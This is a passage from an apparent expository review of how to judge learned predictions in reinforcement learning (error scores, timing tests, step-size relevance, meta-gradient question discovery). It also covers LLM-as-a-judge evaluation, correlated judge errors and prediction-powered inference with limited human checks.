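**Error scores can rank the wrong prediction first.** The pulse and arm examples show this for the return error, and the Minecraft example shows it for RUPEE. Work on the Bellman error, the unprojected relative of what RUPEE estimates, adds theoretical support. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) shows that, with a discount of 0.99, two value functions can have the same Bellman error although one is off by 100 and the other by 1. If every estimate is 100 too high, the discounted next estimate is 99 too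 high, so the Bellman error is only 1. The paper also shows that a lower Bellman error in every situation doesn't guarantee a lower value error in any of them.

These results show that the failure is possible, but not that it is frequent. Kearney and colleagues chose the constant feature because they knew it was inadequate. Ranking by return error also does not always fail this way, since it correctly placed the one-feature learner of Modayil and colleagues last. How often trained models resemble tracking estimates is a separate empirical question.

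The Minecraft result is also weaker evidence for human inspection than it seems. Unlike RUPEE, the plots use ground truth and are read by a person. A program could have subtracted both touch predictions from the same ground truth, and judging by the curves, it would probably have ranked the tile-coded model first. The plots' advantage over RUPEE in that experiment may therefore come from the ground truth rather than the person. The case for human inspection rests more on the pulse and the arm, where the score was computed from the actual returns and still favored tracking.

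The designers rejected the constant-feature prediction because it was redundant. This objection applies to almost any prediction that repeats a reading the system already has, so recognizing the failure requires a general idea of what predictions are for but little knowledge of this particular one.

Other failures do depend on what the prediction is for. A warning one step before contact may be enough for a slow robot but too late for a fast one. But a designer can write down a requirement such as "the output must rise at least three steps before contact", which is easy to turn into a program. The designer can then add it to the policy, the cumulant and the discount as a fourth part of the specification.

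Designers have that knowledge for touch, which they specified by hand, but most of the predictions that Modayil and colleagues had their robot learn were about randomly chosen features. Such a feature might be 1 when two neighbouring distance sensors both read within certain ranges. A designer could look at the curve and see whether the prediction anticipates the feature, but could not say whether anyone needs it to, because nobody chose the feature for a purpose. If systems come to choose their own predictions, as Kearney proposes in the 2023 doctoral thesis *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel*, this will be normal.

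Designers may overlook problems even in predictions they specified. In *What is a Good Prediction?*, Kearney and colleagues call the constant-feature model "obviously poor" and say any designer would know this. They knew which model was bad before they plotted anything, so the experiment shows that RUPEE gets a known case wrong, but it doesn't measure how well designers can find failures they didn't introduce themselves. Measuring that would require giving designers unlabelled curves from many models, some faulty, and counting how many faults they found.

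For off-policy predictions, it is largely true that ground truth is available only in simple settings. In a bare square pen, anyone who knows the system's position and heading can work out whether a wall is within reach. In a furnished house, someone would have to send the robot to reach out and check, and some outcomes are too dangerous to collect. Kearney and colleagues note that a system shouldn't have to jump off a cliff to verify that the fall would destroy it.

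The claim is too strong for on-policy predictions, as the group's own arm example shows. A person operating a robotic arm is not a simple setting, yet the comparison required only the recorded elbow angles. Modayil and colleagues also checked their light prediction against logged data, averaging the curves over 100 laps of the pen.

Plots like these can hide variation between approaches, which their makers don't discuss. An average over 150 approaches looks the same whether the prediction anticipates the wall moderately every time or strongly half the time and not at all the other half. The Minecraft plots also cover only one manoeuvre, so they are as selective as the stored records that Kearney and colleagues criticize.

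### Could a program test the timing?

An obvious objection is that the tracking estimate has a simple defect that a program can detect. The estimate moves with the signal or after it, while a useful prediction moves before it. Researchers in time-series forecasting have built several scores that detect defects like this.

*Time Series Forecasting Models Copy the Past* (2022) deals with forecasters that "mimic" the latest value and get a low error by doing so. It scores each forecast twice, once against the value that actually followed and once against the value that came before:

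$$\text{s-MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\hat z_i - z_{i-1}\right)^2$$

Here ẑ is the forecast, z is the actual series, and s-MSE is the shifted mean squared error. If a forecast is closer to the previous value than to its target, it is probably a copy of the previous value. The paper also scores whether the forecaster correctly predicts whether the series will go up or down.

The same idea carries over to the square pulse if one compares each estimate with the current reading as well as with the scaled return. The totals, again calculated for illustration, are:

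| Estimate | Squared error against the return | Squared error against the current reading |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 0 | 2.2 |
| Tracking | 2.2 | 0 |
| On time, 0.2 too high | 4.0 | 6.2 |

Only the tracking estimate is closer to the current reading than to the return. A program could check every prediction for this without anyone looking at a curve. In Minecraft, the check would not have required ground truth, because the record already contained the touch readings that the constant-feature model was copying.

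One can also measure timing directly by sliding the output along the signal to find the shift at which the two correlate best. For the pulse, the best shift is zero steps for the tracking estimate and one step ahead for the on-time estimate. (Adding 0.2 to every value doesn't change a correlation.) *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026), a study of equally accurate forecasters that produce different trajectories, calculates a shift of this kind and divides its size by the largest shift allowed. That score is the same for a prediction one step early and one step late, so one would have to include the direction of the shift to use it here.

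For signals that rise and fall regularly, *TimeSynth* (2026) scores timing errors separately from errors of size and frequency. *Timesynth* (2026), a similarly named framework for health signals, explains why: a model can have a low average error and still put the peaks at the wrong time. It measures the timing error as an angle within the cycle, and leaves out stretches where the true signal is too weak for the angle to mean much. A single touch on a wall has no cycle, so this way of measuring timing error would not suit the touch prediction.

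These tests answer part of the argument, because detecting a tracking estimate is easy to automate, whatever "not easily automated" was meant to cover. But the tests exist because someone noticed that forecasters were copying and decided that this was a fault. The definition of squared error would not have led a program to look for copying.

A prediction can be useless in many other ways, and a test of timing would miss some of them. A touch prediction might rise before every contact but also rise whenever the robot turned in open space. It might anticipate three of the walls but miss the fourth because of that wall's colour. A designer could write a test for either problem, but would have no reason to before seeing it.

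Someone also has to interpret the tests. Some signals drift so that the next change is as likely to be up as down. The best forecast for such a signal is its current value, so a test for copying will flag the best possible prediction as a fault. The test can't distinguish a model that failed to learn something from one that had nothing to learn. The prediction is useless for advance warning in either case, but if there was nothing to learn, it is right for a designer who wanted the most accurate estimate of the next value.

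The objection therefore holds for known failures, but people still have to discover new ones. This is still a considerable concession, because a designer who finds one tracking estimate can write a test and run it on every other prediction. The amount of human inspection needed then grows with the number of kinds of failure, and not directly with the number of predictions.

### The cost of looking

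A designer may still have to inspect many predictions to find a new kind of failure, since nobody knows beforehand which prediction will show it. At one minute per plot, inspecting 2,000 predictions takes about 33 hours. The designer has to repeat this work after any change that could alter the predictions, such as new features, a different step size or a different environment.

One minute is optimistic. Kearney and colleagues needed three sets of curves to diagnose a network of three predictions, and those curves covered a single manoeuvre. Viewing each prediction in ten situations would take a designer 330 hours.

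Learning predictions is far easier to scale up than inspecting them. Modayil and colleagues expected their method to reach millions of predictions within a decade as parallel computing improved. Inspecting a million plots at a minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

The designer could save time by inspecting only some predictions, but this is risky when predictions depend on one another. In Minecraft, one bad touch prediction spoiled both predictions built on it, and RUPEE gave little indication of which of the three to inspect.

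## The case for judging a prediction by what later learning does with it

A poor prediction can spoil others that learn from it, as happened in Minecraft. The problem might show up in the later learning, where a program could detect it without ground truth or anyone plotting a curve. Kearney and colleagues at the University of Alberta have worked on two methods of this sort. One examines the numbers a system adjusts as it learns. The other gives the system a task and uses its success at the task to change what it predicts.

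### A step size for every weight

The learning method described so far uses one step size for every weight. *TIDBD* (Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues, 2018) gives each weight its own step size and adjusts it during learning. It adapts a method Sutton published in 1992 for problems where the correct answer arrives immediately.

TIDBD compares each change to a weight with the recent changes to the same weight. If they go in the same direction, the system is creeping towards a value it could have reached faster, so TIDBD raises the step size. If they go in opposite directions, the system has overshot, and TIDBD lowers it. In the simplest version, the updates for feature *i* are

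$$\beta_i \leftarrow \beta_i + \theta\,\delta\,\phi_i h_i, \qquad \alpha_i \leftarrow e^{\beta_i}$$

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i \delta \phi_i, \qquad h_i \leftarrow h_i\,[1-\alpha_i\phi_i^2]^+ + \alpha_i\delta\phi_i$$

Here φ is the feature's value, *w* its weight, α its step size and δ the temporal-difference error. *h* is a fading record of recent changes to the weight, and the plus sign means a negative value in the brackets counts as zero. The meta step size, θ, sets how quickly the step sizes change. The program adjusts β instead of α because the exponential keeps the step size positive and changes it by a percentage of its current value.

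Suppose a feature's value is 1, its step size is 0.1 and *h* starts at 0. An error of 1 raises the weight by 0.1 and sets *h* to 0.1. If the next error is also 1, β rises by 0.1θ. With θ at 1, far above practical values, the step size grows from 0.1 to about 0.111. If the next error is −1 instead, the step size shrinks to about 0.090.

Kearney and colleagues checked whether this rule could pick out useful features in mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car must reach the top of a steep hill. The system predicted future reward from the car's position and velocity, along with ten random numbers that carried no information. The step size for one useful feature grew over time, while the step size for one random feature stayed close to zero. Their plot shows only these two of the 1,001 features, but they describe both as typical.

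The rule can also become unstable, because a long series of changes in the same direction makes *h* large, which makes the step size grow faster still. *Learning Feature Relevance Through Step Size Adaptation in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Kearney, Veeriah and colleagues, 2019) added two safeguards from an earlier method, AutoStep. One divides each change in β by a slowly fading record of the largest recent change. The other shrinks the step sizes whenever an update would more than cancel the current error. In a small grid world, the protected version did at least as well as ordinary temporal-difference learning from every starting step size, for some choice of θ. Someone still had to choose θ, though the choice mattered less.

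Part of the motivation was practical. Kearney and colleagues point out that people who use robotic arms have little time for tuning, and that designers can't test a prediction on data from every situation the arm will encounter. On 24 recordings of people controlling such an arm, one version of TIDBD predicted the gripper's position with less error than ordinary temporal-difference learning and two other ways of adjusting step sizes. This is good evidence that the method helps a system learn, but using the step sizes to judge what the system has learned is a separate idea.

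### Dividing the weight by the step size

Kearney and colleagues reasoned that a good model has features that suit the question, and that such features should give a reasonable prediction even while the system is still learning or the environment is changing. They therefore extended TIDBD to the off-policy learning algorithm behind the touch predictions and repeated the Minecraft experiment. The extension tracks more quantities than the original TIDBD because the off-policy algorithm maintains the second list of weights that RUPEE also uses, and the step sizes affect both lists.

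Step sizes alone did not separate the two touch predictions. Late in learning they were about the same for the tile-coded prediction, which used the pixels, as for the one with a single constant feature. Kearney and colleagues then combined each step size with its weight:

$$\text{relevance}_i = \frac{|w_i|}{\alpha_i}$$

Suppose two features both have a step size of 0.01, and their weights are 2 and 0.05. Their scores are 200 and 5. The feature with the larger weight moves the prediction much more when it is active. If its updates still agreed with one another, its step size would be larger, say 0.1, and its score would be only 20. So a feature scores high when its weight is large and has stopped changing much.

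This score did separate the touch predictions when averaged over the active features. The constant-feature prediction's score rose as its step size fell, but stayed low because its weight was small.

The step sizes were more informative for touch-left and touch-right. They fell during learning in the versions built on the tile-coded touch prediction, but stayed at about 0.25 throughout in those built on the tracking estimate. They probably didn't fall because the tracking estimate was the learning target, and it kept moving as its single weight changed. RUPEE had shown only a slight difference between these same predictions. The fault in the tracking estimate was visible in the learning that depended on it, without any need for ground truth.

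A large step size was a good sign in mountain car but a bad one in Minecraft. Both readings can be right at different times, because a useful feature's step size grows while the system has something to learn from it and falls once the system has learned it. A useless feature also has a small step size, so the weight is needed to distinguish it from a useful feature the system has already learned.

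Dividing a feature's weight by its step size won't always score useful features above useless ones. A random feature with a weight of 0.01 and a step size of 0.0001 scores 100. A useful feature in a changing environment may need a step size of 0.05 to keep up, and with a weight of 2 it scores only 40. A prediction could then score lower because it adapts, although Kearney and colleagues hoped feature relevance would be a fairer guide than error when the environment changes.

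### How far one experiment can support the score

Kearney and colleagues had built one of the two touch predictions to fail, and they had already compared both with ground truth. Their evidence for the score is that it agrees with this comparison, but the score is meant for settings where nobody can make that comparison. They also introduced the score's formula after step sizes alone had failed to separate the same two models. With only two candidates, a measure that ranked them at random would have a 50% chance of putting the right one first. Touch-left and touch-right add comparisons, but these aren't independent because both learned from the same two touch predictions.

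Using the constant feature is also an unusual way to get a tracking estimate, since its weight has to keep changing. A system can produce much the same output from a feature that repeats the latest reading, with a steady weight near 1. Because that weight is large and the step size would probably be small, the score would be high. The tracking estimate in the square-pulse example is of this kind, and the elbow prediction may have been too. Kearney and colleagues tried the score only in Minecraft, so it is unclear whether it would have detected either.

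Even a constant feature can go undetected. An example is the earlier signal that is 1 on 10 per cent of steps, with a discount of 0 and a step size of 0.01 for every weight.

| Prediction | Score before a touch | Score at other times | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant feature, weight 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Perfect, with weights 1 and 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

Only one feature is active at a time and no weight is negative, so the average active weight equals the average prediction. Both predictions are right on average, so their average active weights are equal. The tile-coded touch prediction in Minecraft had many features active at once, and its weights could differ in ways that this example leaves out. But the example suggests that the difference in scores in Minecraft may have come partly from the number and arrangement of the features. Kearney and colleagues multiply the average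 step size by the number of active features to put the two models on the same scale. They describe this correction for the step sizes, but the weights also depend on how many features are active at once.

The units matter as well:

| Case | Weight | Step size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original feature | 2 | 0.01 | 200 |
| Same feature, values ten times as large | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 2,000 |
| Original feature, cumulant a hundred times as large | 200 | 0.01 | 20,000 |

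None of these changes affects what the system has learned. If a feature's values are ten times as large, its weight must be a tenth as large to give the same prediction, and its step size a hundredth as large to learn at the same speed. Measuring a distance in centimetres instead of metres makes the cumulant a hundred times as large. Neither problem arose in Minecraft, because the tile-coded features were all 0 or 1 and both touch predictions had the same cumulant. Both would arise if someone used the score to choose between a touch prediction and a temperature prediction. A longer horizon also raises the score, because the returns are larger.

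Some of these problems could be fixed, for instance by dividing the score by the typical size of the return. The score would still need to be tested on predictions whose quality its designers didn't know beforehand. In the journal article, Kearney and colleagues say that no application of this kind of prediction used step sizes for evaluation. Kearney's 2023 thesis presents the same Minecraft experiment and notes that future work could use feature relevance to decide which predictions to keep.

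Step sizes have been more clearly useful for monitoring. According to *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, they can reveal that a robot's sensor has failed. Detecting a failure is easier than judging a prediction, because a program can compare a sensor's step sizes with their past values and doesn't have to decide whether the prediction was good to begin with.

### Predictions of a prediction's reliability

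The earlier paper *Introspective Agents* (Sherstan, White and colleagues, 2016) proposed that the system learn how far to trust each of its predictions. It would do this with extra GVFs whose cumulants are signals about the system's own learning, and the paper gave three examples.

A system can track how often it has been in a situation. If a GVF's cumulant is the same positive number everywhere and its estimates start at zero, they rise with each visit, so a low estimate indicates an unfamiliar situation. The system can also use the temporal-difference error of the original prediction to estimate how large an error to expect. Finally, it can estimate the variance of the cumulant or of the prediction from the difference between two GVFs.

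Sherstan and colleagues illustrated the idea with a robot on a grid of nine squares. The robot predicts the colour of the wall in each of four directions and can check a colour only by moving into that wall. It tends to move up and left, and the colour of the upper wall varies a lot. In the upper left corner, the robot has had plenty of practice predicting the upper and left walls. Its expected error is high for the upper wall and low for the left one, so it should trust only the prediction about the left. In the squares it has seldom visited, it shouldn't trust either prediction much. The researchers add that low confidence might be a reason to explore in a safe place and to be careful in a dangerous one.

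This is a position paper, and its grid example illustrates the proposal but doesn't test it. The proposal addresses a real weakness of average error scores, which don't show where a prediction fails, but it uses much the same signals. A tracking estimate of a rare event is nearly always close to the return, so the system would learn to predict small errors for it and would trust it. The confidence estimate is also a learned prediction, so its features limit it too.

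*Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability* notes that a system which looks only at certainty cannot tell a new prediction from a poor one. The article suggests also measuring how much the system has been learning, so that the system doesn't discard a prediction too early.

Sherstan and colleagues say that a system's predictions are useful only to the extent that they help it obtain reward. Neither confidence nor feature relevance measures this. A prediction can be well learned and reliable but still be of no use for anything the system has to do.

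### Letting reward change the question

A designer normally chooses what each GVF predicts. A system could instead do this automatically by proposing predictions at random and replacing those that seem poor, but it would need a way to recognize the poor ones, and there are infinitely many predictions to propose. In the thesis, Kearney instead uses meta-gradient descent, which gradually changes what a GVF predicts according to how its predictions affect decisions.

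The system has a control learner, which chooses actions and estimates the future reward each will bring. It takes the predictions of a small set of GVFs as extra inputs. Adjustable numbers called meta-weights define each GVF's cumulant as a combination of the system's current observations. In one of the two experiments, they also determine each GVF's policy.

Each step, the control learner finds out how far its estimate of future reward was off. That estimate depended on the predictions, the predictions depend on the GVFs' weights, and those weights depend on the cumulants the GVFs have been learning about. The program follows this chain backwards to calculate how a small change in each meta-weight would have changed the reward estimate:

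$$\omega \leftarrow \omega + \alpha_\omega\,\delta_{\text{control}}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial \omega}$$

Here ω is a meta-weight, α_ω its step size, *Q* the estimated future reward for the action taken, and δ_control the control learner's temporal-difference error. If the estimate was too low and a higher meta-weight would have raised it, the update increases the meta-weight. Meanwhile, each GVF continues to learn whatever its meta-weights currently specify, using ordinary temporal-difference updates.

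*Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (Veeriah, Hessel and colleagues, 2019) had already used gradients of this kind to choose cumulants and discounts. Its system made several ordinary updates and then changed its questions once, according to how those updates had affected performance on the main task. That system used its predictions only to train a neural network, whereas Kearney's control learner uses its predictions when it chooses an action.

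The gradient also saves a great deal of testing. The obvious way to measure a prediction's usefulness is to remove it, retrain the system and see whether it collects less reward. Testing 2,000 predictions this way, with 250,000 training steps each, would take 500 million steps, or about 19 months on a robot running at ten steps a second. The meta-gradient method adjusts all the questions during a single run. But it only calculates the effect of small changes to the questions the system already has, so it may never reach a very different question that would have been better.

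### Monsoon World and Frost Hollow

In *Finding Useful Predictions by Meta-gradient Descent to Improve Decision-making*, Kearney, Günther and colleagues (2021) tested the method on a small farming problem called Monsoon World. The seasons cycle between two monsoon steps and two drought steps. At each step the system chooses whether to water its field, and it receives a reward of 1 if the choice suits the season. It cannot observe the season, only whether the crops grew.

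With these observations alone, the learned behaviour was no better than chance. An expert would add predictions of how long until watering produces growth and how long until not watering does, which together show where the system is in the cycle. The system chose correctly nearly all the time with expert inputs of this kind, and did about as well with two predictions it had specified itself through the meta-weights. Kearney's thesis reports that it matched the expert inputs in this way in 29 of 30 runs.

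In the remaining run the system earned about 0.5 per step, the same as guessing, and its two predictions did not follow the cycle of the seasons. The successful runs therefore didn't succeed merely because they had two extra inputs.

The successful predictions differed from the ones an expert would have written down. One policy was close to "never water", which is one of the expert's policies, but the other was closer to "water a fifth of the time". Even where the predictions' values resembled the expert's, their cumulants and policies could be quite different.

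Frost Hollow, the other problem, is harder because rewards are rare. The system moves along a line with a fire in the middle and a shelter at each end. It gathers heat at the fire and earns a reward when it has enough. Every eight steps, a wind blows for two steps and removes all the system's heat unless the system is in a shelter. The system can observe the wind only once it is blowing, which is too late. In an earlier version, the designers had therefore supplied a prediction of the wind.

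Kearney trained three versions of the system for 249,000 steps and counted the reward over the next 1,000, in which the maximum is 50. The table gives averages over 30 runs:

| Extra input | Reward | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2.9 |
| Expert's prediction of the wind | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Prediction specified by meta-gradient descent | 18.7 | 4.2 |

In the successful runs, the meta-weights mostly specified a prediction of the system's own heat. Kearney suggests that this prediction covers both the fact that heat leads to reward and the fact that an exposed system is likely to lose its heat when the wind comes.

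The meta-gradient version's advantage over the other two is fairly clear, though less so over the version with no extra input, where the difference is 11.7, a little over twice its standard error. The table doesn't show that the expert's prediction did harm, since the difference between 7 and 3.3 is only about as large as its standard error. Kearney also chose each version's settings by its reward in the final 1,000 steps, the same steps the results cover. This favours versions with more settings to tune, and the meta-gradient version had one more than the expert version.

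Many earlier systems with hand-chosen predictions had earned about 30 on the same problem, and the best, with a highly specialized set of features, had earned about 40. Those systems learned in a different way. Kearney concludes that a prediction's usefulness depends on both the environment and the learner that receives it. If so, an expert who knows exactly how the wind works may still choose the wrong prediction for a particular learner.

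### Useful for one task

Reward is a better test than error for the failure that Kearney and colleagues began with. If a control learner already has the touch reading, a tracking estimate that repeats it won't earn any more reward, but an estimate that rises before contact will if the task involves avoiding walls.

But a wrong prediction can also raise the reward. In the earlier numerical example, the constant-feature estimate faded gradually once contact ended. The fading values are worthless for predicting whether the robot would touch a wall if it reached out. But they indicate how long ago the robot last touched something, which could be valuable in a maze to a control learner that has no memory. A designer who kept the estimate because it raised the reward, and still called it a touch prediction, might later build touch-left on it.

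Meta-gradient descent is less exposed to this than a simple contest between predictions, because the reward changes each GVF's question but the GVF still learns the correct answer to it. Someone who wants to reuse the prediction elsewhere then has to work out what it predicts, and Monsoon World suggests that the prediction's values are a poor guide to that.

The dependence on a task is harder to avoid. A system that specifies its predictions by their effect on current reward has no incentive to learn about walls until they reduce that reward. Training on many tasks would broaden what it learns, but someone would have to supply the tasks and their rewards, and we could still infer little about the next task from the result.

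The experiments are also small. The systems specified two predictions in Monsoon World and one in Frost Hollow, with discounts that Kearney had fixed in advance. Kearney and colleagues report that the method is sensitive to the step sizes of the meta-weights. Both the paper and the thesis leave open how it would perform with richer observations or in a changing environment. Kearney also leaves open how a system should choose how many predictions to make, and how it could arrange them in layers such as touch and touch-left.

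These experiments still relied partly on inspection. The reward showed that the Frost Hollow system had found something useful, but Kearney had to examine the meta-weights to learn that it was predicting heat. This was manageable because the cumulant combined only nine inputs: seven for location, one for wind and one for heat. A cumulant built the same way from every pixel of the Minecraft image would have more than 150,000 weights.

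## The case for machine judges and sparing use of human checks

Kearney and colleagues wrote in 2020 that inspection is not easily automated. Language models have since taken over a good deal of it as machine judges, which score the outputs of other models. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) proposed using them for open-ended questions, because human ratings are costly to collect and it is extremely hard to write a grading program for answers that can take any form. According to *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), developers now use machine verdicts to compare models, to supply rewards during training and to filter synthetic training data. The same paper writes a judge as a function of two things:

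$$\hat{y} = J(x, C)$$

Here *x* is the output, *C* is the context that someone supplies with it, and ŷ is the verdict. For the touch prediction, *x* could be a plot of the predictions. *C* would have to include the ground truth and a note that the robot needs a warning before contact. A model that can read plots might then notice that the constant-feature prediction rises too late. But someone still has to produce *C* for the judge, by finding out where the walls were and saying what the prediction is for.

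### Comparing an answer with a known one

Machine judges do well when *C* contains the correct answer. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a judge and a human annotator graded the same answers to factual questions. They agreed in 98% of cases when a question had one correct answer and in 99.3% when it had several. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, gave its judges the verified answer and a worked solution. A red herring in the question lowered accuracy by an estimated 15.0 points with one judge and 15.2 points with a judge from another company.

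The results were less good in law. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's verdicts on legal answers with those of human raters:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The machine judge and the human graders agreed on 88.3% of the answers, but the model's accuracy would be about 62% by the judge's grades and 72% by the humans' grades. The judge tended to fail answers that were consistent with the official answer but less specific.

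The human raters in that study were two of its authors, who didn't need specialized legal knowledge because they had the official answers and the relevant documents. Most of the expertise was in the answer key. Much the same is true of the judges, which automate the comparison and depend on someone else for the answer. (Answer keys can also be wrong, and two judges who share a faulty key will agree about it.)

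### Judging without the answer

A judge without a reference answer has to rely on its own knowledge. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that such judges tend to credit wrong answers. One reason is that the judge and the model it scores can make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 multiple-choice questions correctly and the judge would answer 80 correctly. They are both right on 65 questions and give the same wrong answer to 10. If the judge passes every answer that matches its own, it will pass 75 and overstate the model's accuracy by five percentage points.

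*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern when it used one model's answers to grade other models. Each judge inflated the scores of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company or family. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) measured how similar judges were to the models they scored on a filtered version of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Scores rose with similarity, and the average correlation was 0.9.

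Adding judges helps only if their mistakes differ. If three judges all mark the same wrong answer as correct, a vote among them will too. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different families tracked human raters better than one large judge did. It also cites a study of two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of a human panel. Rerunning a judge is therefore a poor way to check its accuracy.

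Shared errors can even reverse a ranking, as Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved for questions with two possible answers. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 such questions right. Model A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, while model B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. Whenever a model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the model down:

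| Model | True score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85 | 95 |
| B | 90 | 90 |

The better model ranks second because it has corrected more of the judge's mistakes. By contrast, Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and it ranked models almost perfectly. An agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge can rank models. If we know only that the judge agrees with the ground truth 85% of the time, its score for a model could be 15 points too high or too low. The ranking of two models is then certain only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points.

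Someone also has to tell the judge what the output is for. Judges often prefer longer answers, and whether this should be corrected depends on that purpose. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested a correction for length on a set of summaries that people had scored for quality. The correction made the judge worse at picking out the best summaries, because the people had also preferred the longer ones. It helped on another test, where length was unrelated to quality.

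### Correcting many verdicts with a few human checks

A biased judge can still be useful if people measure its bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a few measured outcomes with many machine predictions. It makes no assumptions about how the machine arrives at its predictions. Applied to a judge, the method is simple. The judge scores a large number of outputs, and people check a small random sample that the judge has also scored. The average difference between the human and machine verdicts on the sample is then added to the judge's overall score:

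$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde s_j\right)$$

Here *s̃* is the judge's verdict (1 for a pass and 0 for a fail), and *s* is the human verdict. The first sum covers the *N* outputs that only the judge scored, and the second covers the *n* outputs that both scored.

For example, suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. People check 200 more and find that the judge passed 15 wrong answers and failed 5 right ones. The judge passed 10 too many out of 200, so it overstates accuracy by 5 points, and the corrected estimate is 75%.

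The variance of the estimate has one part for each sum:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde s)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(s-\tilde s)}{n}$$

In the example, the first part is 0.16/10,000 = 0.000016 and the second is 0.0975/200 = 0.00049. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 200 human checks. The table gives the standard error, the square root of the variance, for this judge and model:

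| Machine verdicts | Human checks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 2.2 points |
| 10,000 | 800 | 1.2 points |

Another 990,000 machine verdicts make no visible difference, while another 600 human checks nearly halve the error.

If the judge's verdicts have little to do with the truth, the correction adds noise, and the result can be worse than using the human checks alone. *PPI++* (2023) deals with this by choosing a number, λ, that sets the weight of the machine verdicts. At 0 the estimate ignores the judge, and at 1 it is the formula above. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. In the example, the best λ is about 0.77, and it lowers the standard error only slightly, from 2.24 points to 2.14.

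The outputs that people check have to be chosen at random. If people check the easy outputs because those are quicker, they will measure the judge's bias only on easy outputs. The verdicts in the sample also have to come from people or another source more trustworthy than the judge, and this requirement is easy to compromise when people's time is short. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of judges for self-improving programming agents, human experts scored 15 of the 54 code-quality cases. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so the reported agreement is mostly between models, as the paper acknowledges.

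A judge's bias must also be measured separately for each model, because it depends on which mistakes the judge shares with that model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* therefore recommends calibrating each pair of judge and model against ground truth. Each new model then needs new human checks, and the experts may no longer be available. *EuroExec* (2026), which had experts evaluate language models on decisions that executives face, notes that access to those experts is lost over time, so extending the benchmark to newer models becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study.

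For a touch prediction, the equivalent of the 200 checks would be to have the robot reach out at 200 random moments, which would take far less work than reaching out at every moment. Estimating how well a whole new way of behaving would turn out requires a different method. *PERRY* (2025) explains that the standard method assumes the cases exist and only their outcomes are missing, whereas here both the sequences of events and their returns have to be generated.

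Prediction-powered inference also estimates only an average, and a small sample will often miss rare kinds of failure. If a failure affects one output in a thousand, 200 random checks have only an 18% chance of including at least one case.

### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the human work

In the example, 200 human checks plus the judge were about as informative as 400 human checks alone. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, no unbiased way of combining human and machine verdicts can cut the number of human checks needed by more than half. This limit holds however many machine verdicts one collects.

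The theorem has several assumptions:

- Each output is either right or wrong, and the judge gives a verdict of the same form.
- People check a random sample, with every output equally likely to be chosen.
- The estimate has to be right on average, whatever the judge's bias.
- The method uses only the verdicts and doesn't model how they depend on the individual question.
- The judge agrees with the ground truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

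The proof has two parts. First, Dorner and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference with the best λ is already the best method under these conditions. With unlimited machine verdicts, it multiplies the value of each human label by

$$\tau = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. The judge can account for a share ρ² of the variation in the true scores, and people have to measure the rest. If ρ² is 0.5, each label is worth two.

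The second part shows that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5 when the judge is no better than the model. Suppose the model and the judge are each right 95% of the time. The correlation is highest if the judge catches every wrong answer, so that its only mistakes are right answers it fails. It then fails 10% of the answers, and only half of those are really wrong. This gives ρ² = 0.9/1.9, or about 0.47, which makes each human label worth 1.9 labels used without the judge. As both accuracies approach 100%, the value of each label approaches 2 but never reaches it.

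Most judges will do worse, because they make both kinds of mistake. A judge that passed 95% of answers at random would agree with the truth 90.5% of the time in this example. It would have no bias on average, but it would save no human labels.

How close judges come to the limit depends on the models used, though the theorem itself does not. Dorner and colleagues tested the leading models of 2024. On MMLU, another multiple-choice test, the best possible factor stayed below 2 except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In chatbot comparisons, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting a judge express uncertainty helped a little, but the factor still didn't exceed 2 when the judge was weaker than the model it judged.

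A better judge can save more. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on the saving rises to a factor of 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, to a factor of 20. The actual saving can be smaller. In the earlier example, the judge was wrong 10% of the time and the model 25%, so the limit was a factor of 5, but the actual saving was only about a factor of 2.

There may be no judge more accurate than the newest and most capable models, which are the ones people most want to evaluate. The main way around this problem is to find tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. *Agent-as-a-Judge* covers judges that work through explicit checks before reaching a verdict. If such checks make the judge more accurate than the model, the theorem's last assumption fails and larger savings in human labels are possible. A judge that has the correct answers also avoids the limit,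 but evaluators who already have those answers don't need human labels.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

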